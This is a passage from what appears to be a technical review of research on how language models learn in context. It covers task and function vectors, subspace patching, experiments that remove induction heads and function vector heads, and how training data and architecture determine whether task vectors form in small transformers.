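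The two tasks that transferred poorly were counting the colours and counting the fruits in a list of three words. The models got better at counting with more examples, but vectors made from 32 examples recovered less than half of that accuracy. Overwriting the colon's activation might erase information about the list that earlier layers had collected there, but this can't be the whole explanation, because adding function vectors leaves the existing activation in place and didn't solve the problem either. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to keep track of intermediate results, which may be spread over several positions and layers.

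Task vectors were also limited on longer answers. A single vector worked throughout the answer on some tasks that repeat one operation or rearrange a whole list, but it usually supported only the first operation when each word needed a different one. Vectors for the later operations formed at the commas between the answers, but inserting those alone didn't fully restore the rest of the task. Qwen3 models showed the same broad pattern.

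This is evidence against the idea that a model compresses all its examples into one vector and then stops using them. In an ordinary prompt, the examples remain available, so the model can form a new task representation at each comma, which it can't do when run with one inserted vector and no examples.

### Does a small subspace carry the task?

A task vector in Llama-3-8B consists of 4,096 numbers, but tasks may differ in only a few of the directions these numbers can describe. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, develop this idea from linear regression. Suppose every task is a vector $w = U\beta$, where $U$ is a fixed matrix and $\beta$ has only $r$ numbers. The answer to a query is then

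$$y = w^\top x = \beta^\top (U^\top x),$$

so a model that knows $U$ has to infer only $r$ numbers from the examples, however long $x$ is. The researchers prove that the prediction of a standard regression method on such tasks splits into an estimate of $\beta$ and an error that leaks in from irrelevant directions.

They looked for a similar subspace in Llama-3-8B, using 34 relations such as country to capital and prompts with 12 examples. They identified the directions in the residual stream at layer 30 that varied most closely with the correct outputs, and kept about 70 of them. Then they compared a run with consistent examples to a run on the same query with corrupted ones, and copied only these directions across:

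$$\tilde r = r_{\text{corrupted}} + P\,(r_{\text{clean}} - r_{\text{corrupted}}),$$

where $P$ keeps the part of a vector that lies in the subspace. Accuracy was 40.0% without patching and 66.0% with consistent examples. Patching 73 directions brought it to 60.5%, or 78.8% of the way. Patching the other 4,023 left it at 40.0%.

Patching in the subspace from a run on a different relation made the model's answer follow that relation 58.8% of the time, compared with 2.3% for a random subspace of the same size and 3.3% for one taken from an unrelated task. The effect therefore depends on which directions are patched, not just how many.

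These directions may represent the answer instead of the task. Layer 30 is almost at the end of a 32-layer model, and the clean run contained the same query as the corrupted one, so the activation may already encode "Paris" instead of "name the capital". Tang and colleagues also chose the directions for their connection to the correct outputs. Yang and colleagues' trained late-layer vectors pointed directly towards answer words, which makes this a serious possibility. A dummy query would help to rule this out, as it did for Hendel and colleagues. Without one, the 78.8% can't be compared with the 80–90% from the original task-vector experiments. Tang and colleagues note that patching a subspace can change a model's behaviour even if the model doesn't normally use that subspace, and they don't claim to have found the full mechanism.

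A subspace of 73 dimensions is consistent with the rank-one limit of Dong and colleagues because the dimensions describe how activations differ between prompts, while the rank describes what one task vector can do to different queries.

### Does the model normally use a task vector?

Hendel and colleagues tested whether a task vector could override visible examples. They gave the model examples of one task and overwrote the activation at the last arrow with the vector for another. When the examples gave the next letter and the vector was for converting to uppercase, the model gave the uppercase letter 77% of the time. Without the vector, it had scored 92% on the next-letter task. When the examples gave the past tense and the vector was for the "-ing" form, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

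The later layers could still have used the examples to recover the task they showed, but they mostly didn't. This suggests that the arrow's activation midway through the network largely determines which task the model does. A third pair is weaker evidence. When the examples showed picking the last item in a list and the vector was for picking the first, the model picked the first 78% of the time. LLaMA 7B does so 87% of the time with no examples, so erasing the arrow's activation might have caused much of this. That can't explain the uppercase result, because none of the models converted letters to uppercase without examples or a vector.

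Still, an inserted vector may work even if the model would never have formed it itself. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) cites earlier research that found more than 800 nearly orthogonal vectors (ones pointing in almost unrelated directions) that produced the same behaviour. It also cites evidence that inserted vectors can act through "dormant pathways", separate from where the model appears to store the information. If hundreds of different vectors can produce the same behaviour, showing that one of them works doesn't show that the model normally uses it.

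The task vectors that models do form also depend on the prompt's format as well as the task. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, extracted function vectors for seven relations, such as antonyms and plurals, from ordinary word pairs and from multiple-choice questions. Vectors for the same relation in the two formats were nearly orthogonal.

In one test on Llama 3.1 70B, the query was "salty" and the prompt mixed antonyms with French translations. The antonym vector from English word pairs raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The antonym vector from multiple-choice questions instead raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, which is how answers such as "(d)" begin in that format. Each vector therefore seems to represent how to answer an antonym question in a particular format. Todd and colleagues found that function vectors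 worked with 20 other prompt layouts, but those layouts changed only the prefixes and separators, not the kind of answer required.

Opiełka and colleagues also looked for heads that represented a relation the same way in every format. In all four models they tested, none of the five best heads of this kind were among the five best function vector heads. Vectors built from these format-independent heads raised the probability of "sweet" whichever format the vectors came from, but had almost no effect when the prompt contained no examples. The most abstract representation of "antonym" is therefore not the one that causes the model to produce antonyms.

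*Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models* (2024) tests what a model normally relies on by removing information instead of inserting it. It blocks attention to the instructions and examples from a chosen layer onwards. If the model can still translate, the positions after the examples must already contain the task by that layer. This is closer to normal use because the model forms its own representation of the task for the actual query. However, the information could be spread over all the query's tokens, so success wouldn't show that a single vector carries it.

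*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) ablated individual heads and found separate ones for recognising a task and for learning its mapping. The recognition heads move the activations into the space of possible answers, and the learning heads turn them towards the correct one. If this division holds generally, a model could use something like a task vector to recognise the task and still need the examples to choose an answer. That would fit the mixed letters, where the vector could supply the right letter but not the right case.

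Experiments that insert vectors or ablate heads start with a model that can already learn in context, so they don't explain why it has that ability. Hendel and colleagues acknowledge that they don't explain how the network forms a task vector or uses it to compute the answer. To find out why training produces such vectors, researchers have to follow models during training and vary the training data.

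## Do induction heads or function vector heads carry few-shot learning?

When a prompt contains examples, a model might rely on induction heads rather than on function vectors. Repetitive training data favour induction heads. If these heads perform few-shot learning, the data would explain the ability directly, but if function vector heads perform it, we would still need to explain why training on text produces a representation of the task. Researchers have compared the two by disabling each kind of head and measuring how much the model's performance drops.

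### The original case for induction heads

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and proposed that induction heads, including looser versions that match similar tokens, do most in-context learning. They measured in-context learning by the token-loss difference. In models with at least two layers, the difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and then stayed level. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models never formed induction heads, and their token-loss difference never improved much.

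The models' predictions changed as one would expect from copying. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, they got better at completing "The Dursleys", a name that had already appeared. They got worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

Two things can happen at the same time without one causing the other, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. An induction head normally needs an earlier layer to mark each token with the one before it. They let every head $h$ mix the key at position $j$ with the key at the previous position,

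$$k_j^h \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k_j^h + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\big)\,k_{j-1}^h,$$

where training sets the number $\alpha^h$ and $\sigma$ keeps the mixing weight between 0 and 1. This gives a head the information it needs without an earlier layer. One-layer models now developed in-context learning, and deeper ones developed it sooner.

Ablation provided the strongest evidence. In small models without MLPs, induction heads accounted for almost all of the token-loss difference. The evidence was less conclusive for small models with MLPs, and the researchers did no ablations on their largest models. In a model with 13 billion weights, they looked for induction heads that also did something more abstract. One head that copied random sequences also handled a few-shot task with lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month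 or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. About 65% of this head's attention from the colons went to earlier lines of the right type. This attention pattern doesn't show whether the model's answer depends on the head.

Olsson and colleagues pointed out a further weakness. Induction heads may form just when a model learns to combine heads in different layers, and this ability could make other mechanisms possible at the same time. Those mechanisms might matter more in large models.

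### Removing each kind of head in twelve models

Yin and Steinhardt made the comparison in seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B, which range from 70 million to 7 billion weights. They gave every attention head two scores:

- The induction score is a prefix-matching score, averaged over 1,000 sequences in which the same 50 random tokens appear twice.
- The function vector score is the one Todd and colleagues used to select the heads for their function vectors.

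They counted the top 2% of heads by induction score as induction heads and the top 2% by function vector score as function vector heads, which is about 20 of the 1,024 heads in Pythia 6.9B for each group. In seven of the twelve models no head was in both groups, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15%. The two scores are still related, since function vector heads typically rank around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads rank about as high on the function vector score.

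The researchers then used mean ablation to remove 1% to 20% of the heads, starting with the highest-scoring, and tested few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks they had not used to score the heads. The models were fairly weak, with average accuracy in the published curves of roughly 20% to 50% for Pythia 6.9B and roughly 10% to 25% for Pythia 160M.

Removing function vector heads lowered accuracy more than removing induction heads, which lowered it more than removing random heads. As more heads were removed, the results for function vector heads and induction heads converged. This could be simply because the two sets of removed heads overlapped more as they grew, so Yin and Steinhardt repeated the experiment, sparing the top 2% of function vector heads when they removed induction heads, and vice versa.

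With this rule, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion weights lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads lowered it substantially, and the gap between the two effects grew with model size. In the 70-million-weight model, removing either kind of head had a similar effect.

However, the comparison somewhat favours function vector heads. Their score measures how much a head helps a model answer a few-shot prompt correctly, whereas the induction score measures attention on meaningless sequences. Using different tasks for scoring and testing prevents the most obvious circularity, but the function vector heads were still chosen for being useful on few-shot prompts. The experiment is good evidence that a head's ability to copy random tokens is a poor guide to its importance for few-shot learning, and weaker evidence that nothing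 resembling induction is involved.

The function vector score also has limits. It shows no clear trend with model size, although the damage from removing the highest-scoring heads does show one. Scores are unusually low in Llama 2 7B, and in Pythia 2.8B, adding the function vector to a shuffled prompt did not restore most of the accuracy.

### How the choice of measure produced the disagreement

The result is different if one measures the token-loss difference, as Olsson and colleagues did. In models with more than 345 million weights, removing induction heads affected this difference more than removing function vector heads did, though less clearly in larger models. Yin and Steinhardt think their findings conflict with earlier work mainly because of the choice of measure. They also point to the earlier focus on small models and the failure to separate out heads that score high as both induction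 and function vector heads.

The token-loss difference can also hide damage. If removing some heads raises the loss by 0.3 at both the 50th and the 500th token, the model predicts worse at both positions, but the difference in loss between them doesn't change.

Something like this happens in a 3-billion-parameter model that Kapl and colleagues trained. When they repeated the ablations, removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more than removing function vector heads did. But when they removed 9% of the heads and looked at each position separately, removing function vector heads generally raised the loss more, even late in the text. That increase soon levelled off, so most of it cancelled out when they subtracted the loss at one position from the loss at the other, whereas the increase from removing induction heads kept growing with position and so showed up in the difference.

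The two measures can move in opposite directions during training. In Kapl and colleagues' models, few-shot performance improved while the token-loss difference shrank, because predictions improved more for early tokens than for later ones.

The measure doesn't explain everything. In Yin and Steinhardt's smallest models, removing either kind of head affected the token-loss difference no more than removing random heads. Olsson and colleagues found their strongest effects in small models, although these effects were clearest in models without MLPs.

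### Evidence that induction heads matter for few-shot accuracy

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, measured few-shot accuracy directly and reached the opposite conclusion. They tested Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B on tasks with arbitrary labels. In three of the tasks, the model has to label a sequence of letters "Foo" if it follows a pattern and "Bar" if it is random. In the others it labels word pairs by category, such as a fruit with an animal or a piece of furniture with a profession. They removed the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores (about 10 or 31 heads in Llama-3-8B) and compared this with removing random heads from the same layers. Llama-3-8B's accuracy, in per cent, was:

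| Task | Examples | All heads intact | 1% induction removed | 1% random removed | 3% induction removed | 3% random removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition (A B A B) | 10 | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Recursion (A B B B) | 10 | 91.5 | 67.9 | 86.5 | 52.9 | 84.6 |
| Centre-embedding (A B C B A) | 10 | 80.4 | 53.0 | 74.6 | 50.7 | 71.5 |
| Word pairs, two labels | 10 | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
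| Word pairs, four labels | 20 | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |

Guessing gives 50% accuracy with two labels and 25% with four, so the model could barely do the letter tasks without 3% of its heads. InternLM2-20B lost less accuracy, falling from 88.1% to 73.4% on repetition without 1% of its heads.

Ordinary classification tasks showed a similar effect. On judging whether a sentence is subjective, removing 1% of Llama-3-8B's heads reduced the benefit of ten examples by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% for random heads. With those heads removed, the model did worse on film reviews with examples than without them.

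Crosbie and Shutova did not measure function vector scores, so some of the heads they removed may also have carried function vectors. But this can't easily explain the results for the top 1%. In most of Yin and Steinhardt's models, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function vector score had no heads in common, so the exclusion rule makes no difference in those models until more than 2% of the heads are removed. Llama-3-8B might have a larger overlap, but someone would have to measure it.

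The tasks are a more likely reason. When the labels are "Foo" and "Bar", the right answer always appears in the prompt, so a model can find a similar example and copy its label. Yin and Steinhardt's tasks include naming the country a park is in and translating from English to German, where the model usually can't copy the answer from the prompt. Induction heads could be important for learning arbitrary labels, while function vector heads matter more when the model has to apply a familiar relation to a new word. Scoring the heads both ways on both sets of tasks would test this.

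The procedures may also differ in where the heads' outputs were replaced. Crosbie and Shutova replaced them throughout the prompt. In their few-shot tests, Kapl and colleagues replaced them only at the last position of the prompt and while the model wrote its answer, so anything the induction heads had computed earlier in the prompt remained intact. For the token-loss difference, they replaced the outputs at every position, so their comparison of the two measures is also partly a comparison of two kinds of ablation.

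Crosbie and Shutova also left the heads in place but blocked them from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. Blocking 1% of the heads this way lowered accuracy on repetition to 65.3%, nearly as much as removing them did. This shows that the heads' contribution depends on that pattern of attention. But the same block would also disable function vector heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the answers in the examples, so the result isn't specific evidence for copying.

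### Induction over roles instead of words

A head might follow the logic of induction without copying words. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for such heads in Llama3-70B. (This is a different Yang from the one who trained task vectors.) Each prompt has two examples of a rule, ABA or ABB, made from random words, then an incomplete third. After "lamp river lamp, oil chair oil, glad stone", the answer is "glad". The model was right 95% of the time.

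To find heads that represent the rule and not the answer, the researchers patched activations between prompts such as these:

- "lamp river lamp, oil chair oil, glad stone" (repeat the first word, so "glad")
- "river lamp lamp, chair oil oil, stone glad" (repeat the second word, so "glad" again)

Both prompts have the same answer. If a head's output contained only the word "glad", moving it from the second prompt to the first would not change the model's answer. If it contained "repeat the second word", the model should answer "stone" instead.

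With this and related tests, they found three groups of heads. Heads in early layers label each word with its role, A or B. Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, attend from the end of the prompt to the last word of each example and predict which role comes next. Retrieval heads in later layers then fetch the word that has this role in the unfinished example. Removing the top heads of any group quickly brought the probability of the right answer close to zero, but they had to remove nearly all of the control heads to get the same effect.

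Across all heads, the symbolic induction score correlated only weakly with the ordinary prefix-matching score (0.13) but strongly with the function vector score (0.82). Yang and colleagues conclude that the output of symbolic induction heads can be thought of as a function vector. If so, function vector heads may perform a kind of induction in which they read the examples' answers and output a role instead of a word.

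This partly supports Olsson and colleagues' idea of looser induction heads. But they found single heads that did both literal and abstract matching, while the correlation of 0.13 suggests that mostly different heads do each kind of matching on this task.

The correlation of 0.82 is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the researchers calculated both scores on the same ABA and ABB tasks, and both scores measure how a head's output affects the answer. It doesn't show that these heads also carry the function vector for other tasks, such as translation. It is also unclear how induction over roles would help a model name a country's capital, since that answer has to come from the model's weights.

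### Models that reuse their layers

The balance between the two kinds of head also depends on how the network is built. Kapl and colleagues compared three language models trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order: an ordinary 36-layer model, a model grown from four layers, and a looped model that reuses some of its layers. They had already tried the last two designs on Omniglot.

In every model, removing function vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, as Yin and Steinhardt had found. But when the researchers removed a larger share of the induction heads, few-shot performance fell more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one, even though the top function vector heads stayed in place. In those two models, induction heads also became more important than function vector heads for predicting tokens late in a text. Since the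 training data were identical, the data alone can't determine how much a model relies on each mechanism.

The grown model finished with higher induction scores, lower function vector scores and better few-shot performance than the ordinary model. Stronger function vector heads therefore don't necessarily make a model better at learning from examples. Kapl and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at each size, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

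### Do function vector heads need induction heads first?

In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no induction heads that had started as function vector heads. They conjecture that induction helps models learn the more complex function vector mechanism.

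They also consider that these heads may do both jobs throughout, and that their induction scores may fall only because their attention becomes more varied. They think this less likely because removing function vector heads that don't have high induction scores still hurts performance a lot.

The fact that induction heads appear first is weak evidence that function vector heads depend on them. Training often produces simple mechanisms before complex ones, whether or not the complex ones need them. The timing also partly explains why heads change from induction heads into function vector heads and not the reverse, since there were no function vector heads early in training. Both kinds of head need to attend to the right place in earlier examples, so a head could score high on induction early on because it had learned this shared skill, not because it had to learn copying first.

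An individual head probably doesn't have to pass through an induction phase to become a function vector head, since some function vector heads had low induction scores at every stage that Yin and Steinhardt examined. The model that Kapl and colleagues grew from four layers also supports this. Ten of its twelve strongest induction heads descend from two heads in the original four layers, while half of its twelve strongest function vector heads descend from two others. The network as a whole might still need induction heads, for example to provide an early training signal that other heads build on.

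Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared, long before function vector heads became strong. Induction heads may therefore support the first stage of few-shot learning even if the finished model hardly depends on them. But Olsson and colleagues also relied partly on similar evidence from timing, which proved a poor guide to which heads finished models use for few-shot tasks. Testing whether induction heads are necessary requires interfering with them during training, for example by changing the pretraining data, as *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) did.

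## How does the training data decide whether task vectors form?

Hendel et al. and Todd et al. extracted their vectors from language models that were already trained, so they couldn't tell what in the training had produced the vectors. Other researchers have since trained small models on artificial tasks, which lets them control the number of tasks, how much the tasks have in common and how often each appears.

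### Tasks that need different computations

Seungwook Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, trained a 12-layer transformer on four kinds of regression task. Each example pairs an input of 16 numbers with an output, which is a weighted sum of four of those numbers plus a little noise. Each kind of task uses a different four, with no overlap, and the weights change with every prompt.

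The model therefore has to identify which inputs matter and then estimate their weights. Once it has identified the task, only four weights are unknown, so four examples without noise are enough to find them. If it hasn't identified the task, it may need as many as 16.

Han and colleagues tracked the activations in the fifth layer during training. Early on, the activations for different tasks overlapped, and the model's errors resembled those of a method that considers all 16 inputs. Then the activations for one task moved away from the rest, and the loss on that task dropped abruptly. Eventually the activations for all four tasks formed separate clusters, and the model solved each task as a problem with four unknowns. The researchers call the separation "task encoding" and the task-specific computation "task decoding", and they consider the two together to make up a task vector.

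To test whether later layers use the clusters, the researchers replaced the fifth-layer activations with the average for a particular task. While three tasks still shared a cluster, swapping those tasks' averages had no effect or helped slightly, but an average from outside the cluster raised the loss sharply. At the end of training, the average for the right task improved the predictions and the average for any other task made them much worse. So the later layers had a separate computation for each cluster that existed at the time. But the examples stayed in the prompt, so the inserted activation only had to convey which inputs matter, and the model could still get the weights from the examples.

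The four tasks were equally hard and equally common, so the data don't explain why one of them separated first. In two of three repeat runs, one task again moved ahead, and in the third all four advanced together. With six tasks and 24 inputs, separation took much longer. The first task separated after about 100 epochs and the last four after about 300. Han and colleagues attribute the delay to the number of tasks, but the larger input may have contributed.

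### Tasks that share a computation

A model gains little from representing two tasks separately if it solves both in the same way. In another experiment, Han and colleagues trained a model on eight tasks in two groups of four, where tasks in the same group shared some relevant inputs. The model's representations of the two groups separated early in training. Within each group, the representations remained mixed even at the end, and the tasks' losses stayed the same.

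They also trained a model on a mixture of linear, sparse linear, quadratic and "leaky ReLU" functions, the last of which are linear except that they shrink negative outputs. The model learned all but the quadratic functions, yet its activations for the different types overlapped heavily. Han and colleagues suggest that the model solved the three types it learned with one procedure for estimating a linear function. When they disabled attention heads one at a time, the same heads mattered for all three types, whereas in the original experiment different tasks seemed to rely on different heads.

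The paper is inconsistent about this result, because an appendix describes a mixture of regression types that did form distinct clusters. This makes the experiment with overlapping inputs better evidence that tasks need to differ in how the model solves them. Natural tasks often overlap too, and Han and colleagues suggest that language models may fail to separate some of them.

### Task encoding in language models

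Han and colleagues then tested Llama-3.1-8B on 12 tasks. In six of them, the model has to give the first noun, verb or other part of speech in a sentence. In the other six, it has to combine two five-digit binary numbers with a logical operation such as AND or XOR. They added control prompts with random answers.

"Task decodability" measures how well the model separates the tasks. Each prompt's task is guessed by majority vote among the ten prompts with the closest activations, and the score is the share of correct guesses. Tasks with higher decodability generally had higher few-shot accuracy. Inserting a task's average activation improved performance by up to about 14% on well-separated tasks but only about 2% on tasks that overlapped with the controls.

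The correlation also held in Llama-3.1-70B, three Gemma-2 models and Mamba 8B, which is not a transformer. Across pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-7B, decodability and accuracy rose together gradually, without the sudden steps seen in the small model, perhaps because a language model learns many tasks at once.

Han and colleagues link decodability to term frequency because AND and OR are common words and formed clear clusters. But NAND and NOR, which are much rarer words, were also among the most separable operations. The share of ones in the answers could explain all four cases. For random inputs, AND and NOR give a 1 in a quarter of positions, and OR and NAND in three quarters. XOR and XNOR, the operations that overlapped with the controls, give a 1 in half of positions, as random answers do.

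Separating the tasks is also only part of solving them, as these averages for Llama-3.1-8B show:

| Change to the model or prompt | Decodability, parts of speech | Accuracy | Decodability, binary | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 25.5% | 0.43 | 26.2% |
| Fine-tuning the first ten layers | 0.95 | 69.4% | 0.85 | 90.2% |
| Fine-tuning the last ten layers | 0.68 | 33.9% | 0.43 | 66.3% |
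| A prompt that makes the task clearer | 0.97 | 34.4% | 0.90 | 57.2% |

A model can fail because it hasn't identified the task or because it can't carry the task out. Han and colleagues measured decodability in the middle of the network, so fine-tuning the last ten layers couldn't change it, but that fine-tuning still raised accuracy on the binary tasks by 40 points. The clearer prompt made the parts of speech almost perfectly decodable, yet the model still got about two thirds of the answers wrong.

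### Learning in context without a clear task vector

Some models learn well from examples without forming a vector that works on its own. Liu Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, looked for such vectors in small transformers trained from scratch. (Liu Yang is neither the Yang who trained task vectors nor the one who studied symbolic induction heads.) In their main task, the model must infer a linear function with six weights. They extracted vectors much as Hendel and colleagues had, and the second run contained only the query, so the vector had to convey the whole function.

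In a three-layer model, using the vector gave an average squared error of about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for guessing. The model did somewhat better with the examples in its prompt, so the vector captured most, but not all, of the function.

The researchers found task vectors only when each output in the training prompts directly followed its input, not when an extra token, like the arrow in the fruit prompt, separated them. They suggest that a language model has already learned what an arrow means and uses it as a place to summarise the task, whereas in a model trained from scratch the arrow is an empty placeholder. However, an extra token doesn't always prevent task vectors from forming. Dong and colleagues show that they emerge in linear transformers trained on prompts in which each example is a triplet of input, arrow and output.

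Depth also affected the vectors, which were clearest in models with three to five layers. In deeper models, the information about the task seemed to spread over several layers. After ordinary training, an eight-layer model could learn functions from examples but did little better than guessing when it had only the vector. The vectors were most distinct at about the point where further examples stopped helping, then became less distinct as the prompt got longer.

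Yang and colleagues could produce strong vectors by adding a second term to the training loss:

$$L = \ell(\text{prediction from examples}) + \ell(\text{prediction from the vector alone}).$$

When trained with this loss, eight-layer models did almost as well from the vector as from examples, provided the vector came from a middle or late layer. On ordinary prompts, they did about as well as models trained without the loss. The training data alone therefore don't decide whether a usable task vector forms, since two models can train on the same tasks and learn equally well in context while only one of them has such a vector.

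Strong vectors did have some benefits. In a task with simple arithmetic rules, models with such vectors did much better when the rule changed partway through the prompt. The extra term also improved ordinary in-context learning on the synthetic text that Xie and colleagues had designed. But standard pretraining includes no such term, so the term can't explain why language models form task vectors.

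### Few tasks or many?

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy varied the number of tasks and traced the circuits that formed. Each task is a Markov chain, which moves at random between ten states with probabilities that depend only on the current state, so a table of 100 transition probabilities defines it. They drew $K$ tables before training, generated each training sequence from one of them, and trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next state.

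The model can use four strategies. Suppose the sequence so far is A B A C A B A:

- It can count single states. A makes up four of the seven, so the next state is A with probability 4/7.
- It can count pairs. The current state is A, and B has followed A twice and C once, so the next state is B with probability 2/3.
- It can use the counts of single states to recognise which training chain produced the sequence, then look up that chain's probabilities in its weights.
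- It can use the pairs to recognise the chain, which is more reliable, and then look up the probabilities.

Recognition needs a shorter sequence than counting to predict well, but it works only on chains from training, whereas counting also works on new ones. All the models began by counting single states. Models trained on fewer than about 94 chains then learned to recognise those chains, first from single states and then, gradually, from pairs of states. Models trained on more chains suddenly began to count pairs.

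The circuit that counts pairs is an induction head. It averages the states that followed all earlier occurrences of the current state, rather than copying a single state.

The circuit that recognises chains from pairs also starts by marking each state with the previous one, but its second attention layer spreads its attention over the whole sequence. It calculates

$$v = \frac{e(s_0, s_1) + e(s_1, s_2) + \dots + e(s_{n-1}, s_n)}{n}, \qquad \text{prediction} = g(v, s_n).$$

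The first MLP turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector $e$, and the attention layer averages these vectors. The second MLP, $g$, combines the average $v$ with the current state $s_n$ to predict the next one. The average is a task vector because it represents the chain, while the current state is a separate input to $g$. The first MLP is essential because if $e$ were just the sum of one vector for each state in the pair, the average would depend only on how often each state occurs and would lose the information about pairs.

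Gibson and colleagues tested this by taking $v$ from a sequence generated by one chain and inserting it into a sequence from another. The model then predicted according to the first chain's probabilities. The vectors mainly encoded how probable each training chain was, not the transition statistics.

### Two thresholds with different causes

The threshold at about 94 chains arises because memorisation competes with the formation of an induction head. Memorising more chains takes longer, but the time an induction head needs to form doesn't depend on the number of chains. Whichever circuit predicts better early on gets most of the training signal, which slows the other one down. In 64 runs with 94 chains and different starting weights, the model either formed an induction head fairly early or still had none after 50,000 steps.

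Gibson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing how fast each circuit formed. When they slowed the formation of induction heads, the threshold roughly doubled. When they made memorisation easier by giving the second MLP the identity of the chain, the threshold rose about tenfold. A race between the circuits would produce both results. The first test isolates the effect of speed better, because it changes only how fast part of the network learns, whereas supplying the identity also removes the need to work it out.

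Above 94 chains, the induction head may not last. With enough training, the model eventually switches to recognising chains, which is the transience that Singh and colleagues had found on Omniglot. The wait grows with the number of chains, roughly as

$$\Delta\tau \propto \frac{1}{(7000-K)^2}.$$

With 4,000 chains instead of 1,000, the model would take about four times as long to switch away from its induction head. At around 7,000 chains, the formula gives an infinite time, so the model should keep its induction head permanently. This is an extrapolation, since no run can show that a model will never switch. A different estimate, based on the share of chains that the models memorised, puts this threshold at about 5,000.

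The researchers attribute the upper threshold to limited capacity. In a simplified network with only the recognition circuit, removing one hidden layer from the second MLP lowered the threshold tenfold, while adding a layer to the first MLP made almost no difference. Lengthening the task vector raised the threshold. The network therefore seems to be limited by its ability to turn a task vector into the right probabilities, not by its ability to tell the chains apart. Earlier theories explained the switch between generalising and memorising by either speed or capacity. In this network both matter, but at different numbers of tasks.

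Between the two thresholds, induction heads form before task vectors. Yin and Steinhardt found a similar order in Pythia, where induction heads form before function vector heads. But both kinds of head remain in Pythia, whereas the small network loses its induction head.

A network that uses task vectors can do more than memorise its training tasks. When Gibson and colleagues trained the simplified network on many chains and gave it a task vector of at least about 100 numbers, enough to hold a whole transition table, it predicted new chains almost as well as possible. An ordinary transformer trained on many chains relied on an induction head instead, so the mechanism depends on the architecture as well as the number of tasks.

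### Task vectors as a record of probabilities

A task vector that encodes how probable each chain is resembles the Bayesian account of Xie and colleagues. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, examined this connection in small transformers trained on rolls of biased dice, linear regression and Markov chains. They define the task vector $\theta_k$ as the average activation after a long sequence from task $k$, minus the average over all tasks. In the middle layers, the activation after $t$ tokens is then approximately

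$$h_t \approx \mu_t + \sum_k \beta_{t,k}\,\theta_k + \nu_{s_t},$$

where $\mu_t$ is the overall average and $\nu_{s_t}$ represents the latest token. The weights $\beta_{t,k}$ are never negative and add up to one. The main claim is that they match the Bayesian probability of each task, given the tokens so far.

For an example with two tasks, suppose that fair die A and loaded die B are equally common in training. Die B shows a six half the time and every other number a tenth of the time. The weight on B should be

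$$\beta_B = \frac{P_B(\text{rolls})}{P_A(\text{rolls}) + P_B(\text{rolls})}.$$

A six is three times as probable with B as with A ($\tfrac12$ against $\tfrac16$), and any other number is 0.6 times as probable ($\tfrac1{10}$ against $\tfrac16$). Multiplying these ratios gives the odds:

| Rolls so far | Odds, B to A | Weight on $\theta_A$ | Weight on $\theta_B$ | Predicted chance of a six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
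| None | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 6, 6 | 9 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| 6, 6, 2 | 5.4 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.45 |

Leaving aside the parts for position and latest token, the activation moves along a line between the two task vectors. It starts halfway, gets three quarters of the way to $\theta_B$ after one 6, and moves back a little after the 2. With three tasks, it moves within a triangle.

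In models trained on three tasks, the measured weights followed the Bayesian probabilities closely. The formula explained nearly all the variation in the activations in most layers, but only 52 to 60% in the last two layers of the Markov chain model. Yan and colleagues also replaced the weights with random ones, and the models' predictions moved towards the corresponding mixture of tasks. On the dice, the divergence between the predictions and that mixture fell from 0.11 to 0.03.

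One objection to the original Bayesian account is that a model could make equally good predictions without working in a Bayesian way. These results help answer that objection because, in these small models, the probabilities can be measured inside the network, and changing them changes the output.

### A separate subspace for new tasks

A model can't solve a truly new task just by mixing the vectors of tasks it has learned. If it has learned only dice A and B, no mixture of the two will predict a die that mostly shows ones. To study how models handle new tasks, Yan and colleagues used training data in which three common tasks supplied 90% of the sequences and up to 1,024 rare tasks shared the other 10%.

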